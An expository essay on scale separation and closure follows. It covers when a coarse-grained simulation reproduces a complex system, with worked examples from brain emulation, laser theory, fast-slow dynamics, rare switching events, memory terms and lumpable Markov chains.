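# Scale separation as a test of when a simulation reproduces a complex system's behavior

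## Simulating a system without simulating all of it

Scale separation is a wide gap between the scales at which a system's processes operate. The processes differ by orders of magnitude in size, duration or energy, with little activity in between. Physicists rely on such gaps when they leave details out of a calculation. In *Separation of scales*, Bar-Yam (2015) gives the example of calculating the Earth's orbit by treating the planet as a point, which works even though it ignores the oceans and cities. The idea has since become a test for more contested simplifications. Proponents of brain emulation use it to argue that a computer could reproduce a brain without tracking every molecule, and some researchers hope it will justify describing an artificial neural network by a small set of large-scale features instead of its individual parameters.

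Almost every simulation leaves out most of the system, and the price of doing so varies a great deal. Programs that play old console games on a modern PC pay almost nothing. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020) uses them as an illustration: a Nintendo emulator has to reproduce the console's operations on bits, along with its input and output, but the original circuits and the quality of their silicon should not matter. The reason lies in how engineers design digital chips. In one common five-volt family, any input above 2 volts counts as a one and any input below 0.8 volts as a zero. Every gate sends out a fresh signal well inside those limits, so a wire can pick up about 0.4 volts of interference before the next gate misreads it. Thermal noise on the wire is thousands of times smaller than that. (The gap here is one of voltage. In size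 there is hardly any, since a logic gate consists of a handful of transistors.)

A global weather model divides the atmosphere into cells several kilometers across. Gusts, thermals and the updrafts inside a single thundercloud are smaller than a cell, but they carry heat and moisture upward and so alter the winds that the model does track. The model approximates their effects with a formula, which causes some of the forecast's error. Like the simulation of a console, the weather model leaves out nearly everything. But what happens inside a console's transistor affects the rest of the machine only through the bit it outputs, while these small air motions keep changing the large-scale weather by amounts that the large-scale weather does not determine.

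### The basic terms, in a liter of air

A liter of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A microscopic description gives the position and velocity of each one. A macroscopic description gives a volume, a temperature and a pressure. A rule that leads from the detailed account to the summary is a coarse-graining, and for pressure the rule is an average that takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a molecule of mass m crosses a cubic box of side L at speed vₓ. It delivers a momentum of 2mvₓ each time it strikes the far wall, and it comes back to that wall every 2L/vₓ seconds, so on average it pushes with a force of mvₓ²/L. Add up all N molecules, divide by the area of the wall, and note that on average the molecules move equally fast in all three directions. The result is

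p = N m⟨v²⟩ / 3V

where V is the volume and ⟨v²⟩ the average squared speed. Countless arrangements of molecules share the same average and therefore the same pressure. A gauge cannot tell them apart, because roughly three trillion molecules strike each square millimeter of it every nanosecond and their irregularities cancel.

A model that uses this formula has its cut-off at the molecules. The cut-off is the level of detail below which a summary replaces the real mechanism. The reading on the gauge is the observable, the quantity the model has to get right. If the observable changes, the cut-off may have to move too. For example, a speck of soot floating in the same liter of air jitters because at any instant slightly more molecules hit it from one side than from the other. The pressure is equal on all sides, so a model that used only the pressure would predict no motion.

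Microscopic and macroscopic are relative terms. A parcel of air one meter across is macroscopic for a chemist who starts from molecules and microscopic for a forecaster. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, hold that a real system has no built-in scale or level of description, so the modeler picks one to suit the purpose. For example, an engineer can design a safe bridge without quantum mechanics (Greenspan, *Renormalization Roadmap*). But Bokulich observes in *Taming the Tyranny of Scales* that most natural systems, in the geosciences and beyond, are active on many scales at once. For these systems, there may be no single convenient level, even once the purpose is set.

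### Simulation and emulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) examined what it would take to scan a human brain and run it as software. They used "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also matches the causal process that produces them, at some chosen level of description. That level may differ between parts of the system. For example, a program emulating a computer can let the host machine do the arithmetic, but it may need a detailed model of the electronics to reproduce an analog video effect.

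They give a formal version in a footnote. A system has a state x(t), which changes by a rule f under inputs I and produces outputs through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the original if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when given the same inputs and started from nearly the same state. The simulation is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabeling of the states.

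Unlike a one-to-one relabeling, a coarse-graining loses information, because it maps many detailed states to a single summarized one. A model built from neurons therefore cannot count as an emulation of the brain's molecules. At best it emulates the brain as described at the level of neurons, and only if the neurons' behavior, at that level of description, follows a rule that depends only on their present state and inputs. This property is called closure. The definition of emulation assumes closure, and whether the brain has it at any level above the molecules is the point in dispute.

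### Four standards of reproduction

A simulation can reproduce a system's behavior in at least four senses, and they call for different amounts of detail.

The strictest standard requires a simulation to match the system's exact trajectory, with the same state at the same moment for as long as the simulation runs. In a chaotic system this soon becomes impossible because small errors grow exponentially. An initial difference δ becomes roughly δe^(λt) after time t, where λ measures how unstable the system is, and any process that the model omits keeps adding small errors. More detail therefore helps very little. If errors double every day, a starting measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten days. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that a brain model would probably fail this standard. They note that even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so the brain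 very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics, in which case nothing could simulate it under their strict definition.

They respond that the brain is also noisy but still passes through meaningful states. They suggest that emulation might be defined less strictly, so that the error in the model or its parameters need only be smaller than the noise already in the system. The copy will drift away from the original, but along a path the original might have taken. This seems a sensible standard, and perhaps the only one a brain model could meet. However, a consistent error can matter even when it is smaller than the noise, because random disturbances partly cancel over time, whereas consistent ones add up. A clock that gains or loses one second a day at random will typically be off by about 19 seconds after a year, while a clock that loses half a second every day will be off by three minutes. Similarly,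 if a model made every synapse (the junction between two neurons) very slightly too weak, the error might stay below the noise at each moment and the model could still go badly wrong over months.

The softer standard in effect requires a simulation to reproduce only the statistics of a system's behavior, meaning how often it does one thing or another over many runs, rather than its trajectory. A simulation can meet this standard while leaving out a great deal of detail. American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* uses the epidemic models for COVID-19 as its example. These models treat the movement of people through a city or country much like the flow of a fluid, and they represent the incompletely known biology of the pathogen with one parameter, the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each patient infects. Such a model can give a useful estimate of how many people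 will fall ill next Tuesday, but it cannot identify them.

An intervention (a deliberate change to part of the system) can make the omitted details matter. Consider two diseases with a reproduction number of three. A patient with disease A infects one person every two days, for six days. A patient with disease B infects three people every two days, for two days. In the simplest epidemic models, A and B eventually reach the same share of the population. But if a health service isolates every patient after two days, the reproduction number of A falls to one, while B spreads as before. A model that contains only the reproduction number can't predict this difference, because the intervention changes how long patients can infect others, and that detail lies below the model's cut-off.

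Where scales do separate, a summary of the system at one scale can predict the effects of interventions at that scale. Bar-Yam gives the example of a new celestial body entering the solar system. Astronomers could work out the consequences from the orbital motions alone, as long as it did not shatter a planet. So far, we can't rely on this for brains. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, note that passive recordings of neural activity are often insufficient to determine a model's parameters. Two models can fit the same recordings but predict different results when an experimenter silences a group of cells, so they want tests to include responses to controlled perturbations.

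Matching a system's behavior in untested conditions is the hardest standard to guarantee. Linssen and Koene compare a weather model based on the temperature and rainfall of previous days with one that computes the currents of the atmosphere. The two might make similar predictions in ordinary use, but Linssen and Koene expect the mechanistic model to generalize better to situations it was not adjusted for. Zanichelli and colleagues make the point with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

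Knowing the mechanism helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a simplification will hold in new conditions. The pressure formula above was derived from mechanics, yet it fails for carbon dioxide compressed at room temperature to a little under 60 atmospheres, where the gas starts to turn liquid because its molecules attract one another. The derivation ignored this attraction, which hardly matters in a thin gas. Similarly, a cut-off that is safe in every condition tested may fail in the next one because an effect it leaves out becomes important.

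### Three claims under one name

Sandberg and Bostrom took the idea of scale separation from the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand, citing her paper *Scale separation as a condition for quantitative modelling*. The paper is about reduction, the attempt to explain a whole by its parts. A laser consists of atoms and light, but equations for the atoms will not necessarily yield numbers for the laser as a whole, such as the point at which it begins to emit its beam. Hillerbrand argues that microscopic equations yield such numbers when their scales separate, as they do in the laser, and that the same approach has not worked for turbulent flow because its scales do not separate. She emphasizes numbers because a microscopic model may show that a system is unstable without giving the value of any macroscopic quantity. The Earth's orbit is a simple case in which the numbers can be calculated. It involves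 many bodies, but two are enough for most purposes, because even Jupiter at its closest pulls on the Earth with less than a ten-thousandth of the Sun's force.

Brain emulation copies the parts of the brain at some level and lets the rest follow, rather than deriving large-scale laws from small-scale ones. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore list scale separation among their explicit assumptions, namely that there is at least one cut-off between the atoms and the whole brain at which a complete database of the parts is enough to reproduce higher functions, in the best case those of a particular individual. They add that a demonstration that no such level exists would show whole-brain emulation to be infeasible. The assumption gets stronger as the cut-off moves up, from fairly weak just above the atoms to very strong at whole neurons.

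They also use "scale separation" in two senses. They introduce it as a difference in scale that can uncouple processes from one another, but a few paragraphs later they apply it to a level at which the larger dynamics is "not functionally sensitive" to the smaller. Researchers can measure a difference in scale in nanometers or milliseconds, but to establish insensitivity they have to alter the smaller processes and see whether the larger dynamics changes.

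In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) define separation of scales for neural networks without requiring a gap. They want interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, to produce summaries with a limit on error. Changes confined to the discarded detail should not move a chosen observable by more than a stated tolerance. Separation of scales becomes a property of a good coarse-graining, which researchers would have to find and then prove or check by experiment. They call the property non-trivial and leave open how much of it carries over from physics. An earlier call for collaborators on the same program, *Opportunity Space Renormalization for AI Safety*, had proposed to test it as "conditional causal independence" between fine-grained and coarse-grained phenomena, which is closer to closure than to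 a limit on error.

Hillerbrand's condition concerns a gap in the microscopic equations, the assumption behind brain emulation concerns a level that suffices on its own, and the demand made of neural networks concerns a tolerance. Simple cases show that a system can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. A pencil is hundreds of millions of times longer than an air molecule, yet if it stands perfectly balanced on its point, molecular impacts can determine which way it falls. A diver's limbs are nearly as large as the rest of the body and move just as fast, so there is no real gap, but the diver's center of mass follows an arc that depends, air resistance aside, only on its own position and velocity at take-off. In many cities, the average of past Julys predicts next July's mean temperature to within two or three degrees without accounting for any storms, although one July's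 average does not determine the next. Evidence of a gap in the brain would therefore not settle whether Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption holds, and a network could stay within the tolerance that Greenspan and colleagues want without having a gap.

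## Time scales that separate: the laser and the elimination of fast variables

A single ratio measures the gap that Hillerbrand's condition requires. It compares the slowest process that a model leaves out with the fastest one it keeps:

S = (rate of the slowest process left out) / (rate of the fastest process kept)

The scales separate when S is much larger than one, and Hillerbrand asks for a difference of about an order of magnitude. The ratio uses the extremes because one slow process among those left out can make the model inaccurate, however fast the others are. For lengths or forces, the ratio is defined similarly, for example as the weakest force kept divided by the strongest force ignored.

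Hillerbrand's simplest case is the Earth's orbit, where the ratio is between forces. The Sun's pull on the Earth is only about 180 times as strong as the Moon's, a far smaller ratio than for Jupiter, but astronomers can handle this by treating the Earth and Moon as one body and following their common center of mass. Hillerbrand points out that the two-body model would fail if an object the size of Jupiter orbited some distant center and occasionally came close to the Earth's path. Even without such an object, small errors accumulate. Over roughly a hundred thousand years, the weak pulls of the other planets change the orbit's shape. The Earth's distance from the Sun now varies by about 3% over a year, but at times it varies by more than 10%.

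### From 10²³ atoms to one equation

In a laser, mirrors send light back and forth through a material while an outside source keeps exciting the material's atoms, which is called pumping. Light that passes an excited atom can trigger it to emit more light with the same wavelength, direction and phase. If the pumping is weak, the cavity between the mirrors loses light faster than the atoms can add it in this way, and the device glows like an ordinary lamp. Above a critical pump strength, a single coherent wave builds up.

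The semiclassical theory of the laser, which dates from 1962, treats the atoms with quantum mechanics and the light as a classical wave. Each atom k has a dipole aₖ, which measures how strongly its charge oscillates with the light, and an inversion σₖ, which is positive if the atom is more likely to be excited than not. In the simplest case, with one light wave tuned exactly to the atoms and no noise, the equations are

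dE/dt = −κE + g Σ aₖ

daₖ/dt = −γaₖ + gEσₖ

dσₖ/dt = Γ(d₀ − σₖ) − 4gEaₖ

Here E is the amplitude of the light, κ is the rate at which it decays in an unpumped cavity, and g is the coupling strength between light and atoms. Without light, the dipole settles at the rate γ, and the inversion settles at the rate Γ to d₀, the value maintained by the pump. A laser has about 10²³ atoms, so no computer could solve these equations directly.

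Near the critical pump strength, however, the atoms replace almost all the light that the cavity loses. If they replace 99% of it, a disturbance of the field lasts a hundred times longer than it would in an unpumped cavity. The field becomes by far the slowest variable, while the atoms settle as quickly as before. In the time an atom needs to adjust, the field hardly changes, so the atom reaches the state it would have if the field were constant. This justifies setting daₖ/dt and dσₖ/dt to zero, which turns two differential equations per atom into ordinary algebra:

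aₖ = gEσₖ/γ,  σₖ = d₀ / (1 + E²/E₀²),  where E₀² = γΓ/4g²

Putting these into the first equation removes all N atoms at once and leaves

dE/dt = [G / (1 + E²/E₀²) − κ] E,  where G = Ng²d₀/γ

The change in E now depends only on E, so the description has closure. It also yields the numbers that Hillerbrand wants from a microscopic theory. The beam switches on when G exceeds κ, that is, when the pump can maintain an inversion above κγ/Ng². It then settles at E² = E₀²(G/κ − 1).

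Haken, who developed the laser theory, presents this step in *Synergetics* as one case of a general pattern. He calls the slow collective quantity an "order parameter" and the parts' dependence on it "slaving." The atoms also produce the field, so the dependence runs both ways. Laser physicists usually call the procedure adiabatic elimination, and according to *Commutation Relations in Adiabatic Elimination* (2024), they adopted it from statistical mechanics. It does not guarantee that the system can be forecast far ahead, because even a few order parameters can behave chaotically, as Haken notes.

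The atoms still have an effect after they are eliminated. For a laser that also contains a light-absorbing material, *Effect of saturated absorption on sub-Poissonian lasing* (2018) derives a similar single equation on the condition that the field's decay rate is the smallest rate in the system. The equation includes two random terms, which come from the atoms' noise.

### How the error depends on the gap

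A system with only two variables shows how good the approximation is, because the full solution is available for comparison. Take

dx/dt = x − xy

dy/dt = −g(y − x²)

where g now sets how quickly y moves toward x². If g is large, y stays close to x², and replacing it by x² gives

dx/dt = x − x³

The reduced equation has a resting state at x = 1. A small displacement from it shrinks at a rate of 2, so that after one unit of time about 14% of it is left. In the full system, small displacements from x = y = 1 grow or shrink as e^(λt), where λ solves

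λ² + gλ + 2g = 0

For g above 8, both solutions are negative real numbers. The one closer to zero gives the slow rate, which we compare with 2. Since y settles at rate g and x at rate 2, the ratio S is g/2.

| g | S | Slow rate, full system | Rate, reduced equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2.04 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.76 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, with oscillation | 2, no oscillation |

When the gap is wide, the relative error is about 1/S, or 2% for g = 100. For g = 10, the reduced equation gives a rate that is 28% too low. The error occurs because y lags slightly behind x². Correcting for this lag with y ≈ x² − (2x/g)dx/dt changes the predicted rate to 2/(1 − 2/g), which removes nearly all of the error for g = 100 but only about two thirds of it for g = 10.

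Below g = 8, the reduced equation gives the wrong kind of behavior. With g = 1, if x starts slightly above 1 while y starts at 1, x falls past 1, overshoots by about 30% of the original displacement, then swings back. The reduced equation can't reproduce this, whatever its coefficients. To oscillate, x would have to pass through the same value both rising and falling, but an equation that contains only x allows just one direction of change at each value. The lag correction makes the reduced equation worse at g = 1, since it gives a decay rate of −2, which would mean that the displacement grows.

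The strength of the coupling matters as well as the gap between time scales. *Coherent LQG Control, Free-Carrier Oscillations, Optical Ising Machines and Pulsed OPO Dynamics* (2016) analyzes a class of quantum-optical systems in which the fast part relaxes at a rate of order k², but the coupling between the fast and slow parts also grows in proportion to k. The fast part therefore stays displaced by an amount of order 1/k. A gap of 10,000 then leaves a deviation of about one percent, rather than the 0.01 percent one might expect from the gap alone.

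### Lasers with and without the gap

Real lasers cover the whole range. In helium-neon lasers the inversion adjusts much faster than the light, and Erneux and Glorieux describe them with one equation in *Laser Dynamics*. They cite a 1965 experiment in which Pariser and Marshall recorded how such a laser's beam builds up and fitted the curves with dE/dt = aE − bE³, the same form as the reduced equation for x.

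A neodymium laser, a common solid-state type, has a wide gap in the opposite direction. Its cavity loses light in about a microsecond, while the inversion takes about 250 microseconds to settle. The light still can't be eliminated, because gain and loss cancel once the laser is running, which leaves the light no definite value to return to for a given inversion. If the inversion is slightly too high, the light keeps growing until it has used up the excess, and by then it has overshot. According to Erneux and Glorieux's formulas, a neodymium laser pumped at twice its threshold flickers with a period of about 100 microseconds, and the flicker takes about 250 microseconds to fade to a third. The period depends on the geometric mean of the two lifetimes, so neither variable is fast enough to drop. S therefore has to be calculated from the rates of the coupled system near the state of interest,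 because rates measured on the separate parts can show a gap that the working laser doesn't have.

An erbium-doped fiber laser is a more extreme case. *A microscopic revision of the rate equations* (2026) gives typical rates of 10⁸ per second for the loss of light and 10² per second for the decay of an excited ion, which differ by a factor of a million. The paper's simplified model still keeps one equation for the light and one for the inversion, and eliminates the correlation between them.

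Most models of laser instability eliminate the polarization, the combined effect of the atomic dipoles, and keep the field and the inversion. In *Stabilising and destabilising effects of polarisation dynamics in class C lasers*, Wieczorek and Chow (2013) compared such a model with the full equations and found negligible differences when the polarization decayed at least 20 times faster than the field. When it decayed only 1.5 times faster, in one set of conditions, the full equations gave a less stable laser than the reduced model, but in another set, with a ratio of 2, they gave a more stable one. A modeler could not have predicted the direction of the error from the ratio alone. For a laser that receives some of its own light back after a delay, the reduced model produced regular and chaotic fluctuations that vanished from the full model when the polarization was slow. This is a comparison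 between models, not an experiment, but some quantum-dot and quantum-cascade lasers may have polarization this slow.

### Local scale separation

Scales may separate in one part of a system but not in another. Hillerbrand calls this local scale separation and treats it as a weaker requirement than separation throughout the system. One of her examples is the boundary layer, a concept the engineer Ludwig Prandtl introduced in the early 1900s to explain how fluids flow past solid surfaces.

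A thin plate 10 centimeters long lies edge-on to a wind of 10 meters per second. The Reynolds number, which compares the effects of the air's momentum with those of its internal friction, is about 67,000, so friction is negligible in most of the flow. But the air that touches the plate sticks to it, and the wind speed has to rise from zero to 10 meters per second within a layer only about 2 millimeters thick at the plate's rear edge. Inside this layer, friction matters as much as momentum. A model without friction lets the air slide freely along the plate, and so predicts no drag. Making the air less viscous doesn't remove the problem, because the layer gets thinner and the change in speed steeper.

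Prandtl used two models. He ignored friction outside the layer and kept it inside, where he simplified the equations using the fact that the layer is far thinner than it is long, so the speed changes much more sharply across it than along it. He then matched the two solutions where they meet. Each region has its own gap, though no single simplification works for both. The method requires the modeler to know where the layer is. When a wing stalls, for instance, the layer breaks away from the surface and the division into two regions fails.

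The two-variable example has a similar layer in time. Suppose g = 100 and the system starts at x = 0.5 and y = 5, far from y = x². The reduced equation is wrong for the first few hundredths of a time unit, because y is still falling toward x². By the end of that fall, the effect of y has lowered x to almost 5% below the value that the reduced equation predicts. After that the equation works well if it starts from the corrected value of x. Hillerbrand also counts large-eddy simulation as an application of local scale separation. This method computes the large eddies of a turbulent flow and estimates the effect of the small ones.

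### Rare switches between stable states

Even with a wide gap between time scales, a fast process can, on rare occasions, push a slow variable into a different state. The reduced equation dx/dt = x − x³ has a second stable state at x = −1, which a system that obeys the equation exactly will never reach from x = 1. But fast processes seldom average out completely, and the remaining fluctuations act on x as a small random force.

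The equation describes something like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one at −1 and one at 1, and a hill of height ΔV = 1/4 between them. For weak noise of strength D, Kramers' law gives the average time before the ball crosses from one valley to the other:

average wait ≈ C e^(ΔV/D)

*Chaotic Kramers' Law* (Deser, Römer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for C, which comes to about 4.4 here. If D is 0.05, x typically strays from 1 by only about 0.16, yet it switches after about 660 units of time on average, more than a thousand times longer than it takes to recover from a small disturbance. Halving D raises the average wait to about 98,000 units. Someone who watched the system for a few hundred units might well conclude that the averaged equation was complete.

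The same point holds more generally in the mathematics of averaging. Kelly and Vanden-Eijnden (2016), in *Fluctuations in the heterogeneous multiscale methods for fast-slow systems*, explain that as the gap between time scales widens, the averaged equation becomes accurate over any fixed period, but over very long periods small fluctuations can "pile up" into a large one. Kifer (2007), in *Large Deviations and Adiabatic Transitions for Dynamical Systems and Markov Processes*, finds that the time scale of these rare switches grows exponentially with the gap. A wider gap therefore greatly delays a switch but need not prevent it. Whether this matters depends on the observable. An averaged equation that predicts x well enough over the next ten units of time may be useless for estimating the chance of a switch within a million.

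Adding a random term to the reduced equation can remedy this only if the term represents rare fluctuations correctly as well as ordinary ones. *Large Deviations in Fast-Slow Systems* (2015) concludes that rare transitions in systems with fast and slow variables arise in an "intrinsically different" way from those in a slow equation with standard noise. Deser and colleagues describe one difference: standard noise has no upper limit, so even weak noise will eventually cause a switch, whereas a fast chaotic process may have a maximum strength. In the example above, the pull back toward x = 1 is at most 0.385. A fluctuating force that never exceeds this value can never carry x across to −1, even if its ordinary fluctuations look just like noise.

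Deser and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents whose collapse would cool Europe substantially. They drove the model with fast chaos instead of noise. When the chaos was strong enough to cause switches, the waiting times followed a version of Kramers' law, even where the gap between time scales was too small for the chaos to resemble standard noise. This suggests the exponential law may be fairly robust, although the evidence comes from one small model.

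Shortcuts in a simulation can also make the switching wrong. Kelly and Vanden-Eijnden studied a method that saves time by simulating the fast variables for only a fraction 1/m of each step and extrapolating. This has the same effect as slowing the fast variables by a factor of m, which narrows the gap between time scales. The average behavior is still correct, but the fluctuations become too large and the switches far too frequent. In the two-valley example, m = 2 would double the effective noise and could cut the average wait from 98,000 to 660. Kelly and Vanden-Eijnden solve this by running m independent copies of the fast variables in parallel and averaging their effects, which restores the correct fluctuations and takes no longer if there are enough processors.

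## Closure: when a higher-level description predicts itself

A simulation needs closure because any rule for its next state will sometimes be wrong if that state also depends on omitted detail. A wide gap between scales matters because it often produces closure, as it did when the laser's atoms dropped out of the equation for its light, but a description can also be closed without a gap.

The definition compares two routes to the same forecast. Let x be the detailed state, f the rule that advances it by one step, and φ the coarse-graining. A modeler can advance the detailed state and then summarize the result, which gives φ(f(x)). Or the modeler can summarize first and then advance the summary by some rule F of its own, which gives F(φ(x)). The description is closed if there is an F that makes the two routes agree from every starting state:

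φ(f(x)) = F(φ(x))

If two detailed states share a summary but their successors do not, no F can satisfy the equation, because F receives the same input in both cases. When the detailed rule involves chance, the routes have to agree on probabilities. (Causal abstraction, a way of testing explanations of neural networks, makes a similar comparison for interventions.)

### A chain with three states

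A Markov chain is a system that jumps between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. In a chain with three states, a modeler might lump states 1 and 2 together as A and call state 3 B.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

States 1 and 2 behave differently, but both move to state 3 with probability 0.3. The lumped chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.3 and from B to A with probability 0.4, and these two probabilities are enough to predict A and B exactly. A chain is lumpable when any two states in the same lump have the same total probability of moving to each of the other lumps.

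This chain has no gap in speeds. At each step, an imbalance between A and B shrinks to 30% of its size, while an imbalance between states 1 and 2 shrinks only to 40%. The process that the description leaves out is therefore slower than the one it keeps, and the ratio S is about 0.76. The description is still closed because the split between states 1 and 2 does not affect when the system leaves A.

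The label A no longer determines the system's chance of leaving A if state 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.1 and state 2 leads to state 3 with probability 0.5. Otherwise the system stays where it is, and from state 3 it always goes to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. When it has just arrived in A, its chance of leaving at the next step is 0.3, the average of the two. If it is still there one step later, it is more likely to be in state 1, and the chance falls to 0.24. After ten steps in A, the chance is close to 0.10. The chance therefore depends on the hidden state and, for someone who can't see that state, on how long the system has been in A.

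A modeler might ignore this and fit a single probability of leaving A to a long recording. The best fit, 1/6, gives the correct average stay of six steps but the wrong spread. In the fitted model, 17% of stays last a single step, compared with 30% in the real chain, and stays of more than 20 steps are less than half as common as they should be. If an experimenter puts the system in state 2, it leaves A after two steps on average, but the fitted model still predicts six.

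The model would work if the system switched between states 1 and 2 many times between opportunities to leave. At each opportunity, it would be about equally likely to be in either state, whatever happened before, so its probability of leaving would always be close to 0.3. Scale separation produces closure in this way. The hidden states still differ, but the higher-level description only needs their average probability of leaving.

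Without such mixing, closure requires the probabilities to match, and they seldom do. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) calls lumpability "the exception and not the rule."

### Memory and noise

When a description is not closed, the omitted variables leave traces of a definite kind. The Mori-Zwanzig formalism, which dates from the 1960s, gives their general form. For the variables z that a modeler keeps, it says that

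dz/dt = R(z(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ K(z(t−s), s) ds + ξ(t)

The term R depends only on the present value of z. The integral is the memory term, which adds up the effects of earlier values of z. The last term, ξ, is called noise, although the system may be deterministic. It depends on the starting values of the omitted variables, which the modeler doesn't know. Chorin and Stinis, in *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory*, stress that the equation is an identity. The memory and noise terms follow from the original equations of motion, so leaving them out is an approximation.

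They explain memory with billiard balls. Suppose a model tracks only three of the balls on a table. One of the three hits an untracked ball, which rolls away and later hits another of the three. Nothing in the model at that moment explains why the tracked ball that was hit changes course. The explanation lies in where the first ball was some time earlier.

The two-variable system from the previous section, in which y moves toward x² at a rate g, shows the same three kinds of term. Its equation for y has an exact solution, and putting that into the equation for x gives

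dx/dt = x − x·g∫₀ᵗ e^(−gs) x(t−s)² ds − x·y(0)e^(−gt)

The integral, multiplied by g, is a weighted average of past values of x², and the weights fade over a time of about 1/g. With g = 100, the average reaches back about a hundredth of a time unit. Since x hardly changes in that time, the average is nearly equal to the current x², and the equation becomes dx/dt = x − x³, which is closed. With g = 1, the average reaches back one time unit or more. When x falls to 1, the average still includes earlier, higher values, so x keeps falling. The reduced equation could not reproduce this overshoot.

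Averaging over the omitted variables does not remove the need for a memory term. Chorin and Stinis tested this on two coupled oscillators, where the modeler knows the starting state of one and only the statistics of the other. At first, the averaged equations did better than setting the unknown variables to zero, but their solution kept oscillating forever. The correct forecast, obtained by running the full system from many possible starting states, died away as the initial information became less useful. According to *Renormalization and blow-up for the 3D Euler equations* (2018), neglecting even a small memory term can make a simulation inaccurate.

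*Data-driven dynamical coarse-graining for condensed matter systems* (2023) points out that even without a gap in timescales, exact reduction is possible in theory if the modeler chooses the right variables, which need not be slow. A modeler can also sometimes model the memory instead of dropping it. Tepper, Héry and colleagues (2026) did this for six small proteins in *Reaction-Coordinate-Dependent Non-Markovian Friction Governs Protein-Folding Dynamics*. They described each protein by a single number, the fraction of the folded shape's internal contacts that have formed. The thousands of motions they left out produced two kinds of memory, one lasting about 300 picoseconds and the other between 1.4 and 54 nanoseconds, depending on the protein. They added two auxiliary variables to carry this memory forward. For most of the proteins, the resulting model reproduced the folding and unfolding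 times of the full atomic simulation.

A model without memory can be far off. *Fast protein folding is governed by memory-dependent friction* (2022) finds that memory speeds up folding as much as tenfold, even though it lasts only nanoseconds and folding events are much further apart. In one simulation that *Memory and Friction* (2024) reviews, a protein folded and unfolded only 12 times in 707 microseconds. But a protein spends most of the wait between folding events failing to get over an energy barrier. The memory is negligible only if it is short compared with the time the protein would take to drift across the same range of shapes without the barrier. Someone who compared the memory with the wait instead would see a gap and wrongly trust the simpler equation, as with the neodymium laser.

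The protein models also depended on full simulations of the same proteins. Tepper and colleagues extracted the memory from atomic simulations that covered 125 to 1,154 microseconds and had required a special-purpose supercomputer. Without such a simulation, a modeler would have to measure the memory in the real system.

### Prediction, control and computation

Rosas and colleagues compare a closed level to software, which runs the same way whatever the individual electrons in the transistors do. They ask when a natural system has such a level and define three properties it might have.

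Informational closure concerns prediction. A summary has it if someone with a complete record of the detailed system could predict the summary's future no better than someone who had recorded only the summary. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, the condition is

I(past of detail; future of summary) = I(past of summary; future of summary)

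Causal closure concerns control. To test for it, we group all the detailed histories by the forecast they give for the summary, then group the summary's own histories the same way. The summary is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one. Every difference that affects the summary's future then shows up in the summary itself, and someone who wants to steer it need not adjust the details.

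For any process, the groups of histories that lead to the same predictions, together with the transitions between those groups, form the smallest model that predicts the process as well as possible. A summary of a detailed system is computationally closed if its smallest model is a coarse-graining of the detailed system's smallest model. A scientist could then derive the higher-level theory by simplifying the lower-level one.

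Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together, and that both imply computational closure if the summary depends only on the present detailed state. Computational closure does not imply the other two, and one of their counterexamples is a chain with four states. States 1 and 3 lead to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to state 3 or 4 with equal probability. The summary records states 1 and 2 as heads and states 3 and 4 as tails. If all four states are equally likely at the start, this record looks exactly like fair coin tosses. Its smallest model has a single state, which is trivially a coarse-graining of anything, so the summary is computationally closed. But the hidden state determines the next toss, which the record alone cannot predict, so the summary is not informationally or causally closed.

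The equivalence of prediction and control is weaker than it sounds, because causal closure is defined in terms of forecasts. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that closure guarantees the results of interventions only if the detailed description includes everything relevant. Their definition also lets the modeler use the summary's whole past. Suppose a system cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the modeler labels 1 and 2 as A and 3 and 4 as B. The record then reads AABBAABB, and predicting the next letter perfectly requires the last two. A simulation would have to store the previous letter along with the current one, much as the protein model stores recent motion in auxiliary variables.

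Most of their examples are closed because the parts are interchangeable in some way. In the Ehrenfest model of a gas, molecules occupy two connected chambers, and at each step one randomly chosen molecule may cross to the other side. The number of molecules in the first chamber is closed because, if it holds z of the n molecules, the chance of picking one of them is z/n, whichever ones they are. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) later showed more generally that if relabeling the parts leaves a Markov chain's rules unchanged, the summary that ignores the labels is closed. Such a symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. The three-state chain in the table has none, since swapping states 1 and 2 changes its probabilities.

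A closed description can require far less memory and computation. Tracking the probability of every arrangement of 40 molecules takes about a trillion numbers, while tracking the count takes 41. Rosas estimates that a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need fourteen days to update the full table once and a few femtoseconds to update the count. The fourteen-day estimate is too high because it includes a calculation for every pair of arrangements, and very few pairs are one step apart. A program that skipped the rest would finish in under a millisecond, though it would still have to store the trillion numbers. Rosas also finds that when measurements are noisy, an observer who keeps the reading for each molecule can estimate the count better than one who keeps only the total. A closed model may therefore still need detailed measurements to start from the right state.

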